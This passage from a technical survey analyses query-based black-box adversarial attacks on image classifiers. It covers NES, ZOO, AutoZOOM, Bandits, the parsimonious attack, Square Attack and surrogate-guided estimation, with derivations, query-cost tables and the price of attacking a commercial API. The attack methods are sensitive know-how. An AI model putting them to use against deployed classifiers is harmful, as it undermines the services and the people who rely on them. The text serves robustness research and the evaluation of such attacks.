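For small σ, each difference divided by 2σ is the slope of the loss along u_i, or g·u_i, where g is the true gradient. ZOO uses the same symmetric difference quotient, but with a single pixel in place of the random vector.

Suppose a picture has only two numbers and its gradient is (3, 4), and the random entries are +1 and −1 to keep the sums simple. Along (1, 1) the slope is 7, so the estimate is (7, 7), whose cosine with the gradient is 0.99. Along (1, −1) the slope is −1, so the estimate is (−1, 1), with a cosine of 0.14. The average of the two estimates is exactly the gradient, because two directions at right angles cover the whole plane. An attacker on Inception-v3 would need 268,203 directions at right angles to each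 other, and stops after a few dozen.

The attacker then runs PGD with the estimate in place of the true gradient:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_t)\big)$$

Here L is the loss for the target class, so the step is chosen to reduce it. With η at 0.01 and ε at 0.05, a colour value reaches its limit after five steps in the same direction. Ilyas and colleagues also use momentum, which combines the measurements from recent steps. This helps because the gradient changes slowly from step to step. *Prior Convictions* reports a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps.

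The 2018 paper sets n to 50 but defines it in two ways. In the text, n includes both vectors in each pair, so each step uses 25 pairs and 50 queries. The pseudocode makes two queries for each of n vectors, or 100 queries per step. The calculations below use 50 pairs, as in the pseudocode.

### Does a random probe reveal more than a pixel?

NES needs far fewer queries than a full set of coordinate differences. Each pair of queries still gives only one number, the slope along one direction, so a random probe collects no more information than a coordinate probe, even though it changes every pixel.

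The cosine with the true gradient shows this. On average the estimate equals g, so its component along g has a length of about ‖g‖. But each u_i has a length of about √d in d dimensions, and averaging n such vectors, each multiplied by a slope of typical size ‖g‖, gives an estimate with a total length of about ‖g‖√(d/n) when n is far below d. Dividing the useful component by the total length gives

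$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

With n pairs of queries in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(n/d), which is 0.014 for 50 pairs and 268,203 dimensions. An attacker who instead measures the gradient exactly at n randomly chosen pixel values, as ZOO does, gets the same cosine if the gradient is evenly spread across pixel values.

Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, looked for the distribution of probes that minimizes the error of a two-point estimate as the probes become very short. Probes of constant length achieve the minimum, including random directions on a sphere, vectors of random signs and randomly chosen single coordinates. Gaussian vectors have a slightly larger error because their length varies. With one probe, the expected squared error is d − 1 times the squared length of the gradient for the best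 distributions and d + 1 times for the Gaussian, a negligible difference for an image. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) derives the same d − 1 for a slope measured perfectly along a random direction, so better measurement can't remove the dependence on dimension.

Choosing the directions more carefully doesn't help much either. According to *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* (2026), exactly perpendicular random directions give a lower variance than independent Gaussian ones. But 50 random vectors in 268,203 dimensions are already almost perpendicular, and making them exactly perpendicular would raise the cosine between the estimated and true gradients by about 0.01%.

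*Prior Convictions* argues that NES is essentially optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. It compares NES with least squares, which picks the shortest vector consistent with all the measured slopes, and proves a limit on how much better least squares can do. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized picture, this limit is too loose to be useful. It is 1.25 times the squared length of the gradient, but the difference can never exceed the squared length itself. The conclusion still holds, because the two estimates point in almost the same direction when the probes are nearly perpendicular.

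### Where the saving comes from

Both attackers get the same amount of information, but in different forms. After 50 pairs of queries, the coordinate attacker knows the signs of 50 slopes for certain and nothing about the rest. The NES attacker can guess the sign of each of the 268,203 slopes only slightly better than chance. Many weak guesses are more useful under an L-infinity bound, because it limits how far each pixel may move but not how many pixels may move.

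Ilyas and colleagues don't calculate this gain, but a short derivation gives its size under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose that the loss is linear over the step, that all entries of the gradient have the same size γ, and that both attackers move each pixel value by the same amount η. The coordinate attacker moves n values in the right direction and improves the loss by nηγ. In the NES estimate, each entry is the true slope plus noise that is √(d/n) times as large, so the sign is correct with a probability of

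$$p=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right)\approx\frac12+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The improvement is dηγ(2p − 1), or about 0.8ηγ√(nd). Dividing this by nηγ gives the advantage of moving every pixel:

$$\frac{0.8\,\eta\gamma\sqrt{nd}}{n\,\eta\gamma}=0.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With 50 pairs on Inception-v3, NES gets only 50.5% of the signs right, which means roughly 135,600 correct moves and 132,600 wrong ones. The surplus of about 2,900 correct moves is about 58 times the coordinate attacker's 50 certain moves. With 25 pairs the ratio would be 83.

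NES has a larger advantage over randomly picked coordinates on real gradients, because their entries are uneven in size. The improvement in loss from NES depends on the gradient's L2 length, while the improvement from random coordinates is proportional to the average size of an entry. For a given L2 length, that average is highest when all entries are equal. ZOO can narrow the gap by learning which pixels matter and by working on a coarse grid. With 3,072 numbers in the grid and 128 measured at a time, the ratio is only about 4.

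The comparison is unfair to the coordinate attacker in one respect, because someone who knows a sign for certain can move that pixel value by the full ε at once instead of in steps of η. The table therefore assumes that each attacker makes all their measurements at the original picture and then moves by ε. It still assumes a linear loss and equal entries. It gives the number of queries needed to reach a given share of the white-box effect, which is the improvement from getting every sign right.

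| Share of the white-box effect | Coordinate differences | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26,800 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 53,600 | 8,500 |
| 20% | 107,000 | 34,000 |
| 50% | 268,000 | 244,000 |

Random directions need far fewer queries when a rough estimate is enough, but this advantage disappears soon after the 50% mark. Attackers usually need only a rough estimate. In *Prior Convictions*, an FGSM attack used the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. At ε = 0.05, this single step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

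The advantage disappears under an L2 bound, because moving more pixels means moving each one less. A step of fixed L2 length r along any estimate improves the loss by r‖g‖ times the cosine, and the cosine is √(n/d) for both methods. An NES attacker who still uses only the signs of the estimate improves the loss by about 20% less, because the signs don't show which entries are larger.

### Checking the calculation against optimization theory

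The L2 result matches a finding from optimization research. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) concluded that random directions have no theoretical or practical advantage over ordinary finite differences for standard optimization algorithms. Using one random direction per step saves queries on each estimate, but the steps must be d times smaller, so the method needs about d times as many steps. Matching the accuracy of finite differences takes at least d random directions per estimate.

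Their analysis requires the error to be smaller than the gradient itself. The NES estimate with 50 pairs would not meet this requirement, since its error is about 73 times as long as the gradient, yet the attack works. The primer by Liu and colleagues covers the cases in between. When an attacker averages b random directions, the squared error falls as d/b. Once b reaches d, the attacker is better off measuring the coordinates, which fits the last row of the table.

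The L-infinity part of the calculation has weaker theoretical support. In *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed an algorithm that steps along the signs of a random-direction estimate, and they identified the NES attack as a related method. They argue that taking signs limits the damage from extremely noisy entries. They say the algorithm needs √d times more iterations than with true gradients, which matches the growth in the calculation above, where one pair per step gives about 1.25√d times as many steps. But their bound on the remaining gradient shrinks as √d/√T after T iterations, and taken literally, that requires d times as many iterations to reach the same bound. It also concerns how close the algorithm gets to a flat point, whereas an attacker only needs to cross a decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues didn't run a coordinate attack under the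 same L-infinity bound, which would have tested the calculation directly.

Two other effects might help NES. If a random probe changes every pixel by the same small amount that a single-pixel probe changes one, it typically moves the loss √d times as far, or 518 times on Inception-v3, so the difference is easier to detect in imprecise scores. Berahas and colleagues suspected that random directions might also help in some noisy setting but said nobody had yet found one. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) describes such a setting, in which averaging over several random directions takes fewer samples than coordinate differences, but it doesn't involve image classifiers.

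The other effect is that the number of queries can depend on an "effective dimension" smaller than d. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) shows that this happens under suitable conditions, because a few components cause most of the difficulty. If a classifier's loss curves sharply in only a few directions, an attacker can take larger steps than the worst-case theory allows.

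### The results

In their main test, Ilyas and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network and Inception-v3. For each network, they chose 1,000 test images at random, gave each image a random target class, and set ε to 0.05. The attack used the full list of class probabilities and stopped at the first success or after a million queries.

| Attacked model | Success rate | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
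| CIFAR-10 network | 99.6% | mean 4,910 |
| Inception-v3, 2017 version | 99.2% | mean 24,780 |
| Inception-v3, 2018 version | 99.2% | median 11,550 |

These targeted attacks almost never failed. They used the same settings for every picture in a dataset, without tuning by hand for each one. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the mean number of queries for an ImageNet picture would cost about $59. The whole attack takes less than a twentieth of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient coordinate by coordinate.

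The 2017 mean is more than twice the 2018 median, probably because a minority of pictures took far more queries than the rest. If the mean includes the eight failures at the million-query limit, they alone account for 8,000 of the 24,780 queries. An attacker with one picture should expect to need roughly the median number of queries, but could need many more.

The table of white-box shares gives a rough check on the median of 11,550 queries. In the linear model, a single estimate using that many queries would give about 12% of the white-box effect, so the attack at ε = 0.05 would have the same effect as a white-box attack at ε = 0.006. Changing every number in the image by 0.006 is an L2 change of about 3, close to the 3.43 at which ZOO got an image of a bagel classified as a piano. The real attack recomputes its estimate at every step, so the agreement may be partly luck, but the calculation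 can explain the result without assuming any extra source of information.

The number of queries rises again if the picture must still fool the classifier after being altered. Ilyas and colleagues also made examples that keep the target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. They rotated each picture at random before sending it and maximized the average log probability of the target class over those rotations. They stopped when more than 90 of 100 randomly rotated copies received the target label. On ten ImageNet pictures, with ε doubled to 0.1, the examples succeeded on 95.7% of rotations, but each took 3.78 million queries on average. That is about 150 times the mean without rotation, and would have cost about $9,000 per example. Rotation requires more queries because it adds noise to every measured slope and because one small change has to work at all the angles.

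A substitute must be used on more pictures to save queries over NES than over ZOO. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, a substitute trained with 1.28 million queries would use fewer queries in total than ZOO from the first picture, but fewer than NES only from the 52nd. On CIFAR-10, a substitute trained with 102,400 queries would use fewer than NES from the 21st picture, though few of its targeted examples would transfer.

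### Is it two to three orders of magnitude?

Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. The bagel attack seems to support this claim, since it used 5.12 million queries, 207 times the NES mean of 24,780.

But the two figures come from very different tasks. Chen and colleagues attacked one picture chosen to be hard and kept going after the first success to shrink the change, while Ilyas and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random pictures and stopped each attack as soon as it worked. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed much larger changes. Their bound of 0.05 on each pixel value permits an L2 distance of up to 26, nearly eight times the bagel's final 3.43.

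Later reruns allow somewhat better comparisons. The NES figure for untargeted attacks comes from *Prior Convictions*, which stopped each attack after 10,000 queries.

| Comparison | ZOO | NES | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, full run, against the NES mean | 5.12 million | 24,780 | 207 |
| Bagel, up to first success | 3.9 million | 24,780 | 157 |
| ImageNet, targeted, mean, ZOO rerun by Tu and colleagues | 2.2 million | 24,780 | 89 |
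| ImageNet, targeted, median, ZOO rerun by Alzantot and colleagues | 2.6 million | 11,550 | 225 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, mean, ZOO rerun by Zhao and colleagues | 16,800 | 1,735 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, mean, ZOO rerun by Tu and colleagues | 10,000–26,000 | 4,910 | 2–5 |

For targeted attacks on ImageNet, a factor of about 100 to 200 is a reasonable estimate, which supports the lower end of the claim. The upper end would require ZOO to use about 25 million queries per picture, far more than in any of the tests. For untargeted attacks the factor is closer to 10, and even that overstates the saving, because the mean for NES excludes the 22% of pictures on which it failed within the limit. On CIFAR-10 the saving is small. The calculation for the L-infinity bound also predicts a smaller advantage in fewer dimensions, a factor of about 6 for 50 pairs and 3,072 numbers, although the comparison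 is loose because ZOO has a different goal.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the claim in 2018, still without a direct comparison with ZOO. Some of the saving comes from NES and some from an easier task, but the results don't show how much comes from each.

### With only ten thousand queries

With a limit of a million queries, an attack can succeed on nearly every picture. *Prior Convictions* reran NES on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a lower limit of 10,000 queries each, counting any wrong label as a success. The query counts are means over the successful attacks.

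| Attacked model | L-infinity: queries | L-infinity: failures | L2: queries | L2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,397 | 10.4% | 2,193 | 10.1% |
| VGG-16 | 764 | 10.5% | 1,244 | 11.6% |

The L2 attacks took about 60% more queries on every network. The calculation also predicts that they need more, but the two bounds don't allow equally large changes, so the size of the gap is weak evidence for it. The settings came from a search on Inception-v3, and tuning them for the other two networks might have improved the results there.

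*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports a similar test with the same query limit. On ImageNet, NES failed on 26% of pictures under an L-infinity bound and 42% under an L2 bound, which is close to the Inception-v3 results. On handwritten digits it failed 63% of the time, even though successful attacks needed only 235 queries on average under the L-infinity bound. Because that average is far below the limit, many of the failed attacks probably got stuck and would not have succeeded with a few thousand more queries. The near-perfect success rates reported in 2017 therefore depend on the bound and the settings as well as the number of queries allowed.

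NES soon became a standard baseline for new attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, lists several that keep its basic idea, including one that replaces the Gaussian probes with samples from a trained generative model. Moon and colleagues called NES the weakest of the attacks they compared with their own. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) found that *Square Attack* (2019) failed far less often than NES and used far fewer queries. *Square Attack* tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient. Its better results are consistent with the optimality argument for NES, which applies only to an attacker who treats the gradient as an arbitrary list of 268,203 numbers. The gradients of image classifiers are far more regular than that.

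## Searching fewer dimensions

The cosine between an NES estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d), so an attacker can raise it by making more queries (n) or by searching fewer dimensions (d). The attacker does the latter by restricting the search to a smaller family of changes, such as coarse patterns. This helps only if some of those changes still fool the classifier. ZOO already did this by searching on a 32-by-32 grid. The attacks in this section extend the idea, and the most efficient of them don't estimate a gradient at all.

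### Why coarse patterns work

Suppose the attacker divides the picture into square tiles k pixels wide and changes every pixel in a tile by the same amount in each colour. The number of dimensions falls from d to d/k². The gradient averaged over each tile is the closest such pattern to the true gradient, and c is the cosine between the two. If n is far below the number of dimensions that remain, n pairs of queries give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about

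$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{d/k^2}} = c\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

The tiles therefore improve the estimate by a factor of ck. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and so do their gradient entries. If neighbouring entries were unrelated, c would be about 1/k and the attacker would gain nothing. *Prior Convictions* compared tile-averaged gradients with the originals on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the cosine similarity between the two stayed fairly high even for large tiles.

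The drawback is limited accuracy, because the cosine can't rise above c however many queries the attacker makes, and larger tiles usually lower c. *Square Attack* describes an extreme case, a gradient whose signs alternate like a checkerboard. Every 2-by-2 block then contains two entries of each sign, so brightening the whole block doesn't change the loss, and an attacker who changes only whole blocks would measure a slope of zero everywhere.

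Another way to search fewer dimensions would be to find a few pixels that account for most of the gradient. *Prior Convictions* looked for this concentration in pixels, wavelets and principal components, and found little in any of them.

Successive gradients in an NES attack are also similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They remain clearly correlated even when a single step has an L2 length of 4, which is about the total change that many L2 attacks allow. Earlier measurements therefore remain useful after the image has changed.

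### AutoZOOM: random directions on a small grid

Tu and colleagues kept ZOO's loss and its Adam optimizer but replaced the single-coordinate slopes with slopes along random directions. For ImageNet, their attack, AutoZOOM, searches over a list δ′ of 3,072 numbers. A decoder D turns this list into a full-size change, and the attacker submits the picture x₀ + D(δ′). At each step, the attacker draws a random vector u of length 1 and estimates the gradient of the objective f from two queries:

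$$\hat g=\frac{f(\delta'+\beta u)-f(\delta')}{\beta}\,u$$

Adam then updates all 3,072 numbers. Tu and colleagues also multiply the estimate by a constant, but Adam largely cancels any constant factor. After the first success, the attack averages several directions per step to make the change less visible. Averaging more than four directions brought little benefit.

The decoder can enlarge a 32-by-32 pattern by bilinear interpolation. It can also be half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures into a short code and rebuild them from it. The attacker trains the autoencoder in advance, without querying the attacked model. On ImageNet, the autoencoder helped very little: targeted attacks took an average of 13,525 queries with it and 14,229 with plain enlargement. The test used only 50 pictures, so this difference could be chance. The autoencoder had also been trained on pictures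 from the same ten classes as the test pictures and the targets. Tu and colleagues recommend enlargement as the practical choice.

AutoZOOM needed over 99% fewer queries than ZOO in this test, but smaller dimension can't explain the reduction, because ZOO searched the same 3,072 numbers. ZOO's 2.2 million queries, at 256 per step, amount to about 8,700 steps. AutoZOOM took about 7,100 steps at two queries each. The two attacks needed a similar number of steps, but each ZOO step used 128 times as many queries. AutoZOOM's changes to the image were about three times as large at the first success, by the paper's own measure of distortion. For untargeted attacks, the reduction in queries depends heavily on which ZOO figure one uses. AutoZOOM took 1,695 queries on average, compared with 272,000 for ZOO in the same paper but only 16,800 in Zhao and colleagues' later rerun.

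Tu and colleagues tested the effect of dimension separately. Without the smaller grid, AutoZOOM failed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries. The smaller grid had a quarter of the original dimensions on MNIST and a sixteenth on CIFAR-10, but it saved only 35–40% of queries. Tu and colleagues cite theory suggesting that queries grow in proportion to dimension, which would have meant savings of 75% and 94%. The savings were probably smaller because neighbouring pixels have less in common in such small pictures. NES succeeded on ImageNet in the full space under an L-infinity bound, so AutoZOOM's failure there is not a general limit.

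### Bandits: keeping the estimate between steps

*Prior Convictions* uses both kinds of similarity. Its attack is usually called Bandits, after bandit optimization, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only how well that action did. Here the action is a guess v at the gradient. The attacker draws a random vector u, tests the two guesses v + δu and v − δu by moving the picture a short distance p along each, and shifts v towards the better one:

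$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\,\frac{L\big(x+p(v+\delta u)\big)-L\big(x+p(v-\delta u)\big)}{p\,\delta}\;u$$

The attacker then moves the picture a small step along v and repeats the process, keeping v. (The published pseudocode subtracts the two losses in the opposite order, which would steer an untargeted attack towards a lower loss.)

If the loss is nearly linear, the fraction is about 2g·u, where g is the true gradient. Each round therefore adds the same kind of estimate that NES gets from one pair of queries. NES makes each new estimate from scratch and uses momentum to retain part of the earlier ones, whereas v accumulates the estimates from all rounds. With tiles six pixels wide, v has about 7,500 entries for an Inception-v3 picture. If the gradient stayed fixed, v would have a cosine of about 0.26 with the tile-averaged gradient after 500 pairs of queries. An NES estimate from 50 pairs has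 a cosine of 0.014 with the full gradient. But the gradient drifts as the picture changes, so the real cosine for v must be lower.

Under an L-infinity bound, the attack uses a different update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. The update simplifies to v = tanh(ηS), where S is the sum of the estimates so far. Entries whose estimates consistently have the same sign settle near −1 or 1, and the others stay near zero.

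The paper tested the two ideas separately on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. Under the L-infinity bound, carrying v forward cut the failure rate from NES's 22.2% to 11.6%, and adding tiles cut it to 4.6%. Under the L2 bound, carrying v forward cut the rate only from 34.4% to 30.4%, while adding tiles roughly halved it to 15.5%.

### Why extreme values are enough

If the loss is linear, the best change to each pixel value under an L-infinity bound is +ε or −ε, as in FGSM, because the bound lets every pixel change by the full ε. Real losses are curved, so this isn't guaranteed, but when Moon and colleagues ran white-box PGD to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network, most of the changes ended at +ε or −ε.

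The attacker therefore needs to choose only a sign for each pixel value and can test signs without measuring slopes. There are still 2^268,203 combinations for an Inception picture, so the attacker assigns signs to whole blocks. The argument doesn't apply under an L2 bound, where a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

Moon and colleagues' *parsimonious attack* starts with blocks 32 pixels wide on a 256-by-256 pattern, which makes 192 blocks across the three colours, all set to −ε. The attacker works through them in batches of 64:

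1. For each block in the batch, query the picture with that block switched to +ε and record how much the loss improves.
2. Take the block with the largest recorded gain and measure it again, because other blocks may have switched since. If it still beats the next block's recorded gain, switch it. Otherwise put it back in the list with its new value.
3. When no switch helps any more, test whether switching any block back to −ε would help.
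4. After the last batch, split every block into four and repeat the process on the finer grid, starting from the current signs.

Step 2 saves many queries because the attacker doesn't measure every block again after each switch. It reliably finds the best block only if the gain from switching a block shrinks as the attacker switches others, which isn't always true. In Moon and colleagues' two-pixel counterexample, the first switch raises the loss by 0.57 and the second by 1.43. But on the CIFAR-10 network, a similar greedy search reached losses comparable to those of white-box PGD.

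### Square Attack: guess, check and keep

Square Attack is simpler still. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour channel. For each later query, the attacker picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel within it by +ε or −ε from the original picture, again at random, and keeps the result if the loss improves. Each square initially covers 5% of the picture, which makes it about 67 pixels wide on Inception-v3. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area halves eight times on a fixed schedule, and the squares end up about four pixels wide. Unlike the parsimonious attack's blocks, they don't have to lie on a grid.

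Square changes suit convolutional networks because the networks' filters are also small squares. A filter responds most strongly when the changed area covers it completely. A 6-by-6 square and a 3-by-12 strip both contain 36 pixels, but a 3-by-3 filter fits entirely inside the square in 16 positions and inside the strip in only 10. *Square Attack* tested this on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Every version below eventually fooled the network on all the test pictures.

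| Pixels changed in each query | Signs | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent for each pixel | 401 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour | 339 |
| Square | Independent for each pixel | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | 93 |
| Square | One per colour | 73 |

Using one sign per colour helps for the same reason as tiling. If the gradient is roughly constant across a square h pixels wide, the effects of all h² pixels add up, whereas with independent signs they mostly cancel, leaving a total proportional to h. The paper's convergence proof covers only the version with independent signs, which took twice as many queries as the final attack.

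With the stripes alone, the median number of queries against a VGG-16 network was one, so the first random pattern fooled the network on at least half of the pictures.

### Comparing the results

All the figures in the next table are for Inception-v3. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that each failed attack used its whole limit.

| Attack | Goal | ε | Query limit | Measured by | Success | Mean queries, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
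|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | *Prior Convictions* | 77.8% | 1,735 | 4,590 |
| Bandits without tiles | Untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | *Prior Convictions* | 88.4% | 1,781 | 3,090 |
| Bandits | Untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | *Prior Convictions* | 95.4% | 1,117 | 1,600 |
| Bandits, corrected code | Untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | *Square Attack* | 96.6% | 957 | 1,310 |
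| Parsimonious | Untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | Moon and colleagues | 98.5% | 722 | 870 |
| Square Attack | Untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | *Square Attack* | 99.7% | 197 | 230 |
| NES | Targeted | 0.05 | 100,000 | Moon and colleagues | 99.7% | 16,284 | 16,600 |
| Bandits | Targeted | 0.05 | 100,000 | Moon and colleagues | 92.3% | 26,421 | 34,800 |
| Parsimonious | Targeted | 0.05 | 100,000 | Moon and colleagues | 99.9% | 7,485 | 7,600 |
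| Square Attack | Targeted | 0.05 | 100,000 | *Square Attack* | 100% | 4,584 | 4,600 |
| AutoZOOM, enlarged grid | Untargeted | None | 200,000 | Tu and colleagues | 100% | 1,695 | 1,700 |
| AutoZOOM, enlarged grid | Targeted | None | 200,000 | Tu and colleagues | 100% | 14,229 | 14,200 |

The six untargeted rows at ε = 0.05 can be compared with each other, and so can the four targeted ones. The papers used different random pictures and sometimes different trained copies of Inception-v3, but the effect seems small, because Moon and colleagues' rerun of untargeted NES had a success rate of 80.3%, close to the 77.8% in the table. These differences couldn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 722 and 197 queries. The AutoZOOM rows can't be compared with either group, because that attack has no fixed bound and tries to keep the L2 change small, and its test used only 50 pictures.

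### Why the usual average misleads

Most papers average the queries over successful attacks only. By that measure, Bandits without tiles looks slightly worse than NES (1,781 queries against 1,735), even though it failed about half as often. Its extra successes were on harder images, which take more queries and raise the average. On the images that NES also attacked successfully, Bandits averaged only 1,214 queries.

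Under an L2 bound, average query counts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Square Attack* reports an average of 1,100 queries for its own method on Inception-v3 and 651 for SimBA-DCT, which tests one wave-like pattern at a time. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of pictures and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the pictures where Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

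Restricting the comparison to shared successes fixes this but ignores the extra pictures that the better attack can fool. An attacker who has many pictures and pays for every query needs the total cost. If a share p of attacks succeed with an average of A queries, and each failure uses the full limit B, the cost per success is

$$A+B\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The last column of the table uses this formula. For untargeted NES, failed attacks add 2,850 queries per success, more than the successful attacks use. The result depends on B, so it can only be used to compare attacks tested with the same limit. *BlackboxBench* divides A by p to measure how hard different networks are to attack. This partly accounts for failures, but here it would give only 2,230 queries instead of 4,590.

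The query averages in *Prior Convictions* can be confusing. On VGG16 under an L2 bound, Bandits averaged 594 queries over the pictures on which it succeeded but 1,219 over those on which NES succeeded. This makes sense if the second average counts each Bandits failure as 10,000 queries, since the published failure rates would then give about 1,190. A bug also affected those failure rates. *Square Attack* found that the Bandits code chose its test pictures using wrongly scaled inputs, and correcting this lowered the Bandits failure rate on a VGG-16 network from 17.2% to 10.2%.

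### Is it still worth estimating a gradient?

Under an L-infinity bound, block search is clearly better for an attacker who has only the scores. The parsimonious attack and Square Attack succeed more often and with fewer queries than NES and Bandits, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. Their advantage in success rate grows as the bound tightens. At ε = 0.01, Moon and colleagues reported untargeted success rates of 81% for the parsimonious attack, 72% for Bandits and 48% for NES.

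A likely reason is that block search can test and make a change with the same query. NES and Bandits first use queries to probe the model, then change the image based on the results. In Square Attack, every query is a candidate adversarial example that uses nearly all of the allowed perturbation, and the attacker can keep it immediately if it helps.

Block search also needs less tuning, which helps an attacker because testing settings on an unknown model uses up queries. Bandits has separate settings for probe length, the amount of exploration, two step sizes and the tiles. Even after tuning, it did worse than NES in Moon and colleagues' targeted test. Square Attack's main setting is the initial size of the squares. On ResNet-50, initial sizes from 1.25% to 40% of the picture all averaged fewer than 140 queries, with no failures.

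*BlackboxBench* compares 16 score-based attacks published up to 2023, not including AutoZOOM. Square Attack ranks first among the random-search methods and SignHunter ranks first among the gradient estimators, though SignHunter works much like block search. It flips the perturbation on groups of pixels between +ε and −ε, keeps the flips that help and then refines the groups. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits*, which introduced the attack, describes this as estimating the gradient's signs. In *Square Attack*'s comparison on Inception-v3, SignHunter averaged 471 queries with 1% failures, which places it between the parsimonious attack and Square Attack.

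The benchmark also tested different bounds on ResNet-50. At 1/255, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of pictures. Square Attack reached that rate, and the parsimonious attack reached 27%. At 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. Most methods needed more queries per unit of success against two more recent architectures, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, than against ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Attacks on a current classifier will therefore probably need more queries than the very low counts measured on older networks.

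Estimating a gradient is still useful under an L2 bound, where the argument for extreme values does not hold. In a targeted test on Inception-v3 with an L2 limit of 5 and up to 60,000 queries, Bandits failed on 24.5% of pictures and Square Attack on 33.5%. The test had only 200 pictures, but the nine-point gap is probably not just chance. Gradient estimates can also use information from other sources. The two attacks that *BlackboxBench* ranks highest overall, MCG and PRGF, combine the attacked model's scores with information from a surrogate.

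## Using a surrogate to choose the queries

An attacker with a surrogate and query access can use the surrogate's gradient to choose changes to the input, and query the attacked model to test or correct them. Computing the gradient takes no queries, but it may point the wrong way for the attacked model. Random probes measure the attacked model directly, though each one provides very little information.

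### What a weak hint is worth

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of α with the attacked model's. An estimate from n random pairs of queries has a cosine of about √(n/d), so the surrogate's gradient is as good as

$$n=\alpha^2 d$$

random pairs. For Inception-v3, with d = 268,203, a cosine of 0.05 is worth 0.0025 × 268,203 ≈ 670 pairs, or 1,340 queries. Even the cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured between ImageNet networks would be worth between 27 and 429 pairs at this picture size.

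The attacker can also measure the slope along the surrogate's gradient with one pair of queries. If the cosine is −0.05, the slope comes out negative and the attacker moves the other way, whereas a pure transfer attack would have made the attacked model more confident. Random probes are nearly at right angles to the surrogate's gradient, so they recover a different part of the true gradient, and the squares of the two cosines add up:

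$$\cos\approx\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{n}{d}}$$

| Cosine of the hint | Worth in random pairs | Cosine after adding 50 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0137 |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.0137 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 0.0169 |
| 0.05 | 670 | 0.0518 |
| 0.1 | 2,680 | 0.1009 |

If the hint's cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.05, the 100 queries used on random pairs add almost nothing. If it is 0.001, the pair used to measure the slope along the hint is mostly wasted, because a random pair would have contributed nearly four times as much. If the hint is exactly at right angles to the true gradient, the measured slope is zero, and an attacker who uses every query on such hints makes no progress.

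The figure of 670 pairs applies to a single estimate. Errors from random probes differ at each step and partly cancel if the attacker keeps a running average, but a surrogate's error tends to stay the same. If the true gradient stayed fixed, an attacker averaging 50 random pairs per step would have a better estimate after 14 steps than a hint of 0.05 provides. In practice the gradient drifts, so it takes more steps.

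### Starting from a transferred example

The simplest combination is to attack the surrogate first and start the gradient estimation from the resulting image. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, tested this on ImageNet with four convolutional surrogates and ε = 0.031. The attacker had to get each image classified as a tench, a kind of fish. Starting NES from a PGD example reduced the average number of queries by 44% on VGG-19, which was similar to one of the surrogates, but by only 9% on MobileNet-v2. Starting from a single-step FGSM example saved almost no queries on any of the four attacked networks, and slightly increased the average on VGG-19.

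A good starting point helps only once. NES still needs the usual number of queries for each later step, even though the surrogate could keep supplying a gradient.

### Weighing the surrogate against random directions

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, use the surrogate at every step. Their attack is called P-RGF, and it tilts each random probe towards the surrogate's gradient v:

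$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i$$

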